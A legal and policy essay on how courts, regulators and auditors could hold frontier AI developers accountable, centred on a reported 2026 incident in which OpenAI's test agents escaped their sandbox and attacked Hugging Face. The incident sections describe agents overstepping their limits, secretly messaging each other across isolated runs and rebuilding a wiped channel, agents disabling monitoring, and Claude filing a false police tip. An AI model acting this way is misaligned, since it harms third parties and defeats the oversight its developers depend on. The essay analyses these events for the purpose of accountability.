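Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because it had lost business and knew who was responsible. Someone who fears that a frontier system (one at or near the most capable level) will escape its developer's control usually has no loss to show a judge. Lawsuits work best when somebody has already suffered a harm, can prove who caused it and wants a sum the company can pay. With frontier systems, all of these conditions can fail. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, which gave authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom an actual incident to deal with.

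### Why lawsuits are not enough

Negligence law compensates people for injuries, so if a developer runs a reckless experiment and nobody is hurt, nobody has a claim, however many people it put at risk. A court can sometimes order a developer to stop before anyone is hurt, but the US Supreme Court has generally required plaintiffs in federal court to show that the threatened injury is "certainly impending".

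Four campaign groups, including Public Citizen, are trying a state court instead. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), drafted in November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The groups want a court order, not damages. They allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not understand, and they cite the executives' warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Under the Californian law they are using, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that staff time an organisation diverts to fighting a practice can sometimes count as such a loss. The groups may therefore meet this requirement, but a judge could reject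 the case on that point without considering whether the companies' systems are safe.

Harm spread thinly over many people is hard to take to court. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, notes in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that OpenAI's agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. Each of them may have a privacy claim, but hiring a lawyer could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

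A catastrophe has the opposite problem, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $200 billion runs a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than $200 billion, so the expected cost to its shareholders is only $200 million. Spending $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk would be a bad investment for the company, even though it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm.

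Compulsory insurance can reduce the problem, since an insurer that expects to pay will charge a careless company more. But the campaign groups cite Anthropic's November 2026 warning to prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Congress faced a similar difficulty with nuclear reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended in 1975, operators must buy the private insurance available and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Their liability is capped at the combined total, now roughly $16 billion. Congress, the EU and the UK Parliament have not created an equivalent for AI.

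The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts act earlier by having juries add punitive damages when a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster. The added damages would reflect the harm the disaster would have caused. This would make near misses expensive for developers, but only when an injured person sues. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards of punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, which would usually keep punitive damages low when the harm was small.

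The victim may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face detected the July attack and stopped it without outside help. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face suspected an AI agent acting on its own. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, days passed before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. If OpenAI had missed the connection or kept quiet about it, Hugging Face might never have identified a defendant.

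### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. For accuracy, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents escaped to the internet, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

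The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, and concluded that they were looking for the test's answers. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack a real company, and their instructions to hack applied only inside the test.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, published a brief on the incident in September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the brief, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The agents had also been leaving each other messages across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. When OpenAI wiped their message board, they built another within days.

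In its own report, published on 26 August, OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. This would matter in a negligence case because it suggests that the agents' conduct came partly from choices OpenAI made and could have examined.

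### Who investigated

OpenAI investigated first. In July it told Fortune (2026) that outside advisers were helping and that its own Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. It then let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices and focused on events from 7 to 13 July, so most of the period in which OpenAI missed warnings fell outside their main inquiry. OpenAI could redact their findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

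Arnold and Llerena, two researchers from the Institute for Law & AI, objected that everyone known to have examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", as Common Dreams reported. They want Congress to create a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can compel evidence. That board identifies causes but does not punish anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so airlines and pilots have less to fear from cooperating. An AI accident board on the same model would be good at finding out what happened, but courts and regulators would still have to impose any consequences.

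MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter in which a coalition of other groups also asked for an official inquiry. The Decoder reports that METR wants every developer to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

State officials could demand answers without OpenAI's consent. On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states calling for transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). TechSpot reports that Senator Josh Hawley gave Sam Altman until 1 October to answer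 16 questions, while Senator Richard Blumenthal asked, among other things, about the limits OpenAI had placed on independent investigators. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas and the European Commission's requests followed in the autumn.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's change of corporate structure in 2025, and he made the company sign a binding agreement. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, the agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review the safety of each model. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later.

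### California v. OpenAI

Bonta filed the case on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation oversees. He accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. He also argues that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

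Neither claim requires an injured plaintiff, which is Bonta's main advantage over a private litigant. A nuisance claim can also prevent future harm, because a judge who finds a nuisance can order the defendant to remove its source. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was dangerous. But Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend the doctrine to the marketing of opioids. OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company's servers did not interfere with anyone else's rights. Bonta answers that any product or service that depends on the internet could be attacked next.

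According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta complains that it otherwise answered his subpoenas with material that was already public, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that Bonta's lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him describing the company's efforts since July as "extensive and transparent".

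Bonta wants court orders to stop the practices and abate the nuisance, the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total (80 × $2,500 × 2), a negligible sum for OpenAI. Counting misleading statements instead could produce a far larger figure. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money, since they could change how it tests its models.

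By early December no judge had made a public ruling on any of this.

A prosecution looks less promising. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same act would probably have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a foreign state had done it deliberately. Robert Tappan Morris, the student who lost control of his program in 1988, was guilty under that Act because he had meant to get into other people's computers, even though he hadn't meant to damage them. Nobody has produced evidence that a person at OpenAI meant to get into Hugging Face. The Ninth Circuit has ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing", so prosecutors in California would have to find a person who meant to get in.

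### Who could have acted?

The table lists the legal options available in this event, in which an American developer's agents attacked an American platform with customers around the world. It covers only public authorities.

| | Standard | Information | Body that can judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No specific rule on containing agents; bans on deceptive and unfair practices, public nuisance law, OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California and its own framework under SB 53 | The FTC and state attorneys general, by subpoena | State and federal courts, which can order a halt once somebody sues | In California, $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits; from the FTC, usually an order first |
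| European Union | The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, unless the exemption for testing applies | The AI Office, by formal request since 2 August | The Commission, which can restrict or recall a model on the EU market, subject to the Court of Justice | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| United Kingdom | None on containing agents; data protection law and the ban on misleading consumers | Regulators, but only about personal data or misleading claims | Those regulators, then the courts | Fines for those breaches only |

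Of the two jurisdictions that acted, the United States had the weaker specific standard, yet Bonta got to court first. He could rely on broad old laws and did not need to show that OpenAI had broken a rule about agents. The European Commission has more suitable law, but it gained its enforcement powers twelve days after OpenAI announced its role in the attack. The company could therefore argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what happened in July.

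None of these authorities could have ordered OpenAI to stop the test that week. An American judge could have, but only if somebody had known about the test, filed a case and persuaded the judge that the danger was urgent. The Commission's powers over the market may not let it halt an experiment inside a company's own laboratory. Hugging Face shut out the intruders, and OpenAI later chose to pause its work for a time.

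### If the test had run in London or Paris

If a developer in London had run the same test and its agents had broken into a British company that hosts software, the victim could sue in the High Court without any dispute over jurisdiction. It would still have to prove negligence, and English courts may treat much of its loss, the cost of investigating and cleaning up, as purely financial and refuse to compensate it. The police would face the same difficulty as American prosecutors, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who knew that the access was unauthorised.

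If personal data leaked, the victim would have to report the breach to the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours, but the AI developer might have nothing to report if it held none of the data. The Competition and Markets Authority could investigate whether the developer had misled consumers about safety, which is the nearest British equivalent of Bonta's case. But the AI Security Institute, the public body best able to understand what the agents had done, could not demand the records. Moving the laboratory to London would therefore change little in the British row of the table.

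The AI Office could enforce the rules more easily against a developer based in Paris, because the company's staff, computers and assets would be in the EU. French courts can convict companies as well as people, though the crime of breaking into a computer system still requires somebody to have acted deliberately. The harder question of whether the AI Act covers the test would remain. A Parisian developer that had used only unreleased models would have a stronger defence than OpenAI, which already had one of the models on sale, even though the danger could be greater.

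### Other companies' disclosures

In July KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures of this kind, and warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had failures they had not disclosed. By 24 August, according to LawAI, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had each announced a serious containment failure. Meta's model had entered another company's systems during a test. Google then revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

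The British institute's case shows that government testers have the same technical problem as developers. A law that moved dangerous tests from companies to a public laboratory would change who is responsible for an escape but would not make one less likely.

Anthropic searched its own test records and found four cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. In October it disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on public websites, including submitting a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. The campaign groups say in their complaint that Claude also got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to use as a message board, got into a non-public Australian government health portal and tried to hack the University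 of New Mexico's digital library.

LawAI cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Many of these incidents were presumably minor misbehaviour rather than break-ins.

The public learned about most of this because a company reviewed its own records and decided to publish. Two important exceptions are the July attack, which Hugging Face announced before OpenAI did, and the figure of 80 losses of control, which California obtained through its investigation. OpenAI had already published what it described as detailed reports, yet its public count omitted about two thirds of the incidents it admitted to Bonta. Different definitions might explain part of the gap, but readers of the public reports could not have known it existed.

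California's SB 53 did not close this gap. The July break-in probably fell below the law's reporting threshold, and LawAI points out that even when an incident is reportable, the developer must provide little more than the date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The developer does not have to hand over logs. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished.

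Voluntary disclosure has become riskier since California sued, because a company that publishes its incidents also gives prosecutors and plaintiffs a list of them. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out has some force, but it supports making every developer report, which would remove the advantage of keeping quiet. A law could also protect a company from penalties for reporting an incident while leaving it liable for the incident itself.

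### Systems that never go on sale

The agents in July were taking a test, but developers also use unreleased models inside the company to write code and run experiments, often with fewer restrictions than customers would face. These internal agents can sometimes change the developer's own software or start training another model, which a customer's chatbot usually cannot do. In October, as Bonta notes in his complaint, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

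Kwon and Casper examined how the EU's AI Act, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a 2025 federal bill treat such models, as the law stood in January 2026. They found three weaknesses, to different degrees.

It is not always clear whether the law applies to AI systems that companies use internally. The AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use, and the exemption for systems built solely for scientific research is fairly narrow. But the boundary between research and operation is unclear when the company's main business is AI research. An agent that runs experiments all day, for example, is both an object of research and part of the company's operations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act expressly mention internal use, but they do not define the important word "extensively".

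The rules also assume that a model stays the same for a while after an assessment. A regulator can examine the version of a product that went on sale, but a company can alter an internal model every week, connect it to new tools or let it direct other models. California requires a summary of internal risks every three months by default, so one summary might cover a dozen versions of a model. In the EU, a developer must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the developer largely decides what counts as material.

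The remaining weakness is that regulators don't know which systems exist. When a chatbot is on the market, people complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it, but internal models get no such scrutiny. The 2025 federal bill would have let officials demand code and model weights, but they would have needed to know which company to ask, and the bill had no means of enforcement for systems that developers never released. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and medicines, whose makers must submit trial plans to the regulator before testing them on people.

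SB 53's internal reports give California some information, but LawAI points out that developers must summarise only risk assessments that have been carried out. A developer that rarely assesses its internal models will therefore have less to report. LawAI suggests that a useful report would describe what the model can access, how much of the company's research it directs, and any near misses. Employees could press their companies to include these details, but the state cannot yet require them.

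There are good reasons to regulate the testing of models more lightly than their sale. Regulators want developers to test models for hacking ability, and a company that faced heavy penalties for every mishap might test less. A strict duty to contain dangerous tests would be easier to defend than a duty to seek permission for each one, because a company could meet it by improving its security, without waiting for official approval.

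### Recording who can say no

OpenAI's warnings in May and its pause in September raise the question of who inside the company could have stopped the tests, which none of these laws settles. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit what follows while there is still time, so someone who can only recommend a delay does not have control.

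They would have developers make a record before each important decision, such as releasing a model or letting a group of agents run. It would state:

- who supplied the evidence;
- who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said;
- who made it;
- whether anyone could still stop or undo it;
- what happened afterwards.

An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary that included the name of the person who decided, whether anyone had objected, and whether that person had overridden a warning. The supervisor would keep the objectors' names confidential, so that a junior engineer could speak up without being punished for it. The idea resembles the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line may pull to stop production.

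The proposal has three stages. A company could immediately publish its arrangements on its own. A contract could later give an outsider the power to stop a system, and legislation could then make the arrangement permanent. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record alone only makes a company explain itself, and that accountability also requires the explanation to lead to a correction or a penalty. Under the four-part test, publication would improve the information available, and the outsider would be a body that can judge.

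Naming one person could make them a scapegoat for a decision the whole company pushed them to make. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by having reviewers judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time, and by recording the pressures and objections around it. A chief executive might also sign everything, which would satisfy the rule but tell outsiders little.

The OpenAI engineers who saw the strange traffic in May did not realise it was serious, so they may never have faced a decision that anyone would have thought to record. A record helps when somebody notices a danger and a manager overrules them, but it would do much less in a company where nobody understands the warning until another company calls to report a break-in.

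## Should courts do more while legislatures wait?

California is suing OpenAI under laws much older than the company, and nobody knows yet how broadly a judge will apply them. Most judges in AI cases have faced a similar choice. They can apply an old rule to a new system and risk getting it wrong, or decide the case on a narrower point and leave the main question to a legislature that may never take it up.

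### Reasons for judges to hold back

A judge learns about a technology mainly from two opposing parties and their expert witnesses. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that judges without deep technical knowledge might steer AI development in ways they did not intend, while social norms around it were still forming. Solow-Niederman adds that the facts of one lawsuit may be unrepresentative, and that people who had no part in it must live with the rule. In the Raines' case, for example, safeguards that might have protected a 16-year-old in crisis could be intrusive for a widower who talks to ChatGPT about his grief.

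Some of the questions, such as whether novelists or software companies should gain more from AI, are also choices about who gets what and have no technical answer. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly. But any legislature can amend its statute if it disagrees with a court's reading, and most American state judges, who shape negligence law, face elections of some kind.

The democratic argument is strongest for constitutional rulings. If the Supreme Court wrongly held that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies, Congress could not correct the mistake with an ordinary law. Judge Conway's caution on that point in *Garcia* is therefore easier to defend than the Supreme Court's silence on Section 230, which Congress can amend.

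If a judge dismisses a claim on the ground that only the legislature should extend the law, the injured person bears the loss until the legislature acts. They usually bear it afterwards too, because new laws seldom cover earlier injuries.

### Old law for new machines

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues for a different kind of restraint because he thinks new technology rarely needs new law. He says people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws that age badly. For example, in 1901 Minnesota required elevator operators to hold a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

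He gives several reasons why such laws go wrong. Legislators cannot gather the scattered, local knowledge they would need, a problem the economist Friedrich Hayek described in the 1930s. Large companies have more at stake than any voter and so help to write the rules, which then burden their smaller rivals. Rules are also hard to change once they are in place. He doubts that anyone can write wise rules for generative AI now, because even after at least a century of interest in the question, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good for people.

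Defamation is his best example of old law that already fits. Liability requires publishing a false statement and being at fault, but not a human author. He cites a 1983 Georgia libel case about a phone book that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". On the same principle, a developer would be liable if a chatbot's false accusation came from a defective design, or if the developer knew about the accusation and kept publishing it.

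Accidents are harder, because no one may be able to trace a self-driving car's sudden swerve to a person's mistake. Dickinson would apply a doctrine that English judges used in 1863, after a barrel of flour fell on a man walking past a dealer's window. If an accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness, the court may presume carelessness and leave the defendant to disprove it. In 2013 an American judge used similar reasoning to let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed, even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the software fault.

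Dickinson's argument for legislative restraint depends on judges being active. One of his four principles is "Let Courts Do Their Work". If legislators follow his advice and leave AI to the courts, but judges dismiss cases because they think legislators should decide, neither group decides.

Dickinson's own example shows the difficulty. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to deal with hackers, and Robert Tappan Morris was convicted under it. After Congress widened the Act in 1996, it covered almost every machine on the internet, and employers and prosecutors used it against people who had only broken workplace rules. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. Dickinson presents this as a bad statute that judges eventually repaired. But the Supreme Court first interpreted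 the Act 35 years after Congress passed it, and the lower courts had disagreed about it for decades.

### How delay can decide a case

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) that courts are too slow for Dickinson's plan to work. He cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. *The New York Times*'s 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft had more than 1,300 docket entries (filings and orders) by May 2026 and was still far from resolution in the trial court. In the first months of that year, the docket went from a letter demanding records from Microsoft's Copilot (entry 1,082) to a letter about questioning an expert (entry 1,266). Over about the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled, from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

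Delay matters because companies train models, sign customers and borrow money before courts rule, on the assumption that what they are doing is lawful. Lawyers call these commitments reliance interests. On most disputed questions about AI, a judge could write a plausible opinion either way, and few judges will choose the one that wrecks an industry. Wilf-Townsend estimates that the AI investment Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have planned for 2026 falls between the annual outputs of Sweden and Argentina. By the time a court rules, he argues, only one answer may be practicable. He makes this argument even though he hopes developers win on fair use.

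He also thinks that delay can hold AI back. A company may decide not to sell a diagnostic tool to hospitals because it does not know who would pay for the tool's mistakes.

Delay may settle less than he fears. A judge who finds infringement can order a company to pay without ordering it to destroy its models. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over pirated books and kept growing. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria called it ridiculous to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology, and predicted that developers would find a way to pay authors. He said this in 2025, when the investment was already enormous, although he ruled for Meta.

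Four months after Wilf-Townsend's article, the Third Circuit ruled against the AI company in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. The ruling is only weak evidence against his prediction, because Ross had already closed and no judge had to worry about its customers or investors. A proper test will come only when an appeals court hears a case involving a developer with hundreds of millions of users.

### An illustration of the cost of waiting

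Suppose an appeals court can decide today whether a chatbot is a product, or wait two years for better evidence. The numbers in this example are invented. A ruling today has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, and reversing it would cost 1 unit, because few companies have built their business around it. A ruling in two years has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, but reversing it would cost 4 units.

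- Expected cost of ruling now: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4
- Expected cost of waiting: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8

Waiting halves the chance of a mistake but doubles the expected cost. With these chances of error, waiting is better only if the later reversal costs less than 2 units. Other changes can also alter which option is better.

| Assumption changed | Rule now | Wait two years | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.8 | Rule now |
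| A later reversal costs 1.5, not 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Wait |
| The later ruling is wrong only 5 per cent of the time | 0.4 | 0.2 | Wait |
| Nobody reverses an early mistake for two years, so it costs 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Wait |
| Waiting teaches the court nothing, so the risk of error stays at 40 per cent | 0.4 | 1.6 | Rule now |

The fourth case is the most awkward for anyone who wants bolder courts. An early mistake does little harm only if somebody corrects it early, and the history of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act suggests that courts may not. A narrow ruling reduces this danger because fewer companies will rely on it. Judges can therefore rule narrowly, as Sunstein favors, and still answer the main question for the parties in front of them. A court might hold that an app sold to teenagers as a companion is a product, without deciding whether a chatbot that helps lawyers with research is one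 too.

The last case fits questions that depend on the meaning of a statute, such as whether Section 230 covers text that a company's own model writes. Two more years of evidence will not help much with that question, but they might show a good deal about whether AI-written novels reduce sales of human-written ones, which was the evidence Chhabria found missing.

The calculations leave out what happens in the meantime. People whom a chatbot harms during the two years may get nothing if courts wait, but an early ruling that is too strict could keep a useful medical tool from patients for as long as the ruling stands.

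### Ruling against the side with the lobbyists

A judge who cannot tell what the legislature would want might rule in a way that prompts it to decide. Elhauge (2008), in *Statutory Default Rules*, argues that a judge applying an unclear statute should normally choose the reading the political system would be most likely to enact. Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, explains why courts with poor evidence of what would be enacted may sensibly adopt a reading that legislators probably would not have chosen. The judge rules against whichever side is better placed to obtain a new law. If the ruling is wrong, that side will ask the legislature to correct it, and the response will show what the legislature wants.

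The theory explains the old rule that courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Prosecutors can ask the legislature for a clearer offence, but burglars, for example, have no lobby to ask for a narrower one.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin held that the unclear word "agent" could cover Workday, without relying on Elhauge's theory. A judge applying that theory would reach the same result by asking whether Workday or a rejected applicant could more easily get a hearing in Congress. The Israeli ruling on the coercion of terrorism suspects likewise went against the security service, which, unlike the suspects, could ask for a statute.

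Elhauge's method fails if the legislature cannot respond. The losing side asks for a new law, Congress does nothing, and the provisional reading becomes permanent. Because the judge chose that reading to provoke a response, it may be further from what most legislators wanted than the reading the judge rejected. This can happen even when the losing side is powerful. In copyright, publishers and AI companies both have money and political allies, so each can block the other's bill, and the British government gave up its preferred option without choosing another. Kysar observes in *Penalty Default Interpretive Canons* that a preference for one method of interpretation often reflects a view of the legislative process, and Elhauge's method depends on legislators who respond.

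Elhauge (2007) wrote in a blog post that courts should try to draw out legislators' preferences only in some cases and estimate them in others. Congress has not passed a general AI law, but California's legislators pass several AI laws a year, so a Californian judge who interprets a state statute can reasonably expect them to respond. Their response may still be an exemption drafted by the losing company, which is Dickinson's worry about large firms.

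### Faster procedure

Courts can move quickly. Lin blocked the government's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. In June 2020, when insurers were refusing to pay businesses closed by the pandemic, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority brought a test case against eight insurers on sample policy wordings. The Supreme Court gave the final ruling seven months later. The authority used a scheme that lets English courts settle questions important to financial markets before an ordinary dispute reaches trial.

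Parliament or the judges could create a similar scheme for AI. A regulator could ask a court whether a developer that trains abroad needs British copyright owners' permission, and no claimant could abandon the question halfway through a trial, as Getty did. American federal courts could not copy the scheme completely, because they can decide only real disputes. But a trial judge can let the parties appeal a decisive legal question before trial, as Judge Bibas did in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. A federal appeals court can also ask a state's highest court to settle a point of state law, such as whether a chatbot is a product.

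Wilf-Townsend wants judges to give speed more weight against the value of further evidence. Under the four-part test, faster procedure improves the body that can judge, because a slow court is no practical help to a person who needs an answer this year. It also produces a standard sooner, because companies learn the rule when a court announces it. But it may leave the court with less information. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they had gathered too little evidence, and a shorter timetable would produce more cases like theirs.

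### Strict liability

Courts can also change the standard themselves. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California ruled for William Greenman, who had been hurt when a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool. Without waiting for a statute, the court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product that injures someone. Other states soon followed, and legislatures that disliked the results later limited them. Greenman's case is the best American precedent for a bold ruling on chatbots.

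The rule has since become less strict. Dickinson notes that a plaintiff challenging a product's design must now show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which comes close to proving carelessness. Someone suing over a language model would have to describe a safer model the developer could have built. Dickinson considers liability without proof of fault viable for AI systems that physically injure users or bystanders. He does not press for it, and thinks private insurance covers losses that are nobody's fault more efficiently.

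Rhode Island legislators considered a bill, S0358, in 2025 that would change what an injured person has to prove. According to AI Frontiers, a developer would be liable when its AI injured someone who was not a user, if a human who did the same thing would have been negligent or acted intentionally. Under such a rule, the widow in the Florida State University case could base her claim on what ChatGPT told the gunman, without proving that OpenAI's engineers were careless. If her claim required proof of a state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had it unless the developer showed otherwise.

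Strict liability gives courts a standard to apply and a consequence to impose. Because the company's precautions no longer decide the case, the victim needs less information, but a trial may also reveal less about how the company tests its models. The victim must still prove that the system caused the harm. Strict liability also does not address near misses that injure nobody or catastrophes that cost more than the developer owns.

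### Mandatory disclosure

In the 1980s, travel agents booked flights through a computer system owned by American Airlines. An audit found that the system listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that the airline's president defended the ranking in a congressional investigation as the whole competitive point of building the system. Regulators then wrote rules against the practice.

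Disclosure only supplies information. In the airline's case, Congress could judge that information, and the standard came afterwards. An AI company that had to publish its error rates for different ethnic groups might change its software out of embarrassment, but a rejected applicant would still need discrimination law to win anything.

Courts already force companies to disclose a great deal, but the public rarely sees it. Judges often let the parties keep the documents they exchange confidential, and the documents usually stay confidential after a settlement. Judges could refuse to seal evidence about safety unless the company gives a strong reason. A 1990 Florida law bars the state's judges from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, and voids private agreements that do so. A similar rule could have prevented the chatbot settlements from hiding what the companies knew.

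### Private auditors and the missing shield

Legislators who distrust both judges and regulators have looked to private auditors. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits if they chose to have their models certified by a private body approved by the state's attorney general. If a certified medical chatbot told a patient to take ten times the safe dose, for example, its developer would have had some protection from the patient's lawsuit. The protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature.

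- Under the version of March 2025, the developer would have won by producing its certificate, unless the patient alleged intentional misconduct.
- By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the certificate only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The patient could still win by proving carelessness.
- Under the text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury weighs it with everything else.

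The enacted law therefore contains no shield. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the text, shows that audits are voluntary. A state agency must publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed August amendments that removed a planned state commission and its safety standards, but still opposed the bill. The weakened bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

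The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out the case against the bill's original liability shield. Liability makes companies careful and compensates people who are injured, so immunity would weaken that incentive and leave victims with the loss. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, considered itself one of the few organisations qualified to become a certifier. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans.

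Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argues in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that developers will accept audits in exchange for a liability shield only if they fear ordinary lawsuits. They fear lawsuits most when the law is unpredictable, so anyone who relies on the shield has a reason to oppose clearer law, including clearer rulings from judges. He compares the certifiers to the credit rating agencies that gave risky loans high ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and points out that a private body has no power to stop a dangerous release. He would accept private auditors alongside a government that builds up its own expertise.

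In the four-part test, an auditor supplies information and an expert opinion on it, but only a regulator or court can impose a consequence. A shield would have improved the information, but only by denying a consequence to the people most entitled to one. Under the enacted version, those people can still seek a consequence, but developers have less reason to pay for an audit.

A legislature can solve that problem by making audits compulsory, so that they do not depend on an invitation as METR's reviews do. In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill lets auditors see whatever they reasonably need,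 lets the attorney general read their reports, and gives the public a summary. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill.

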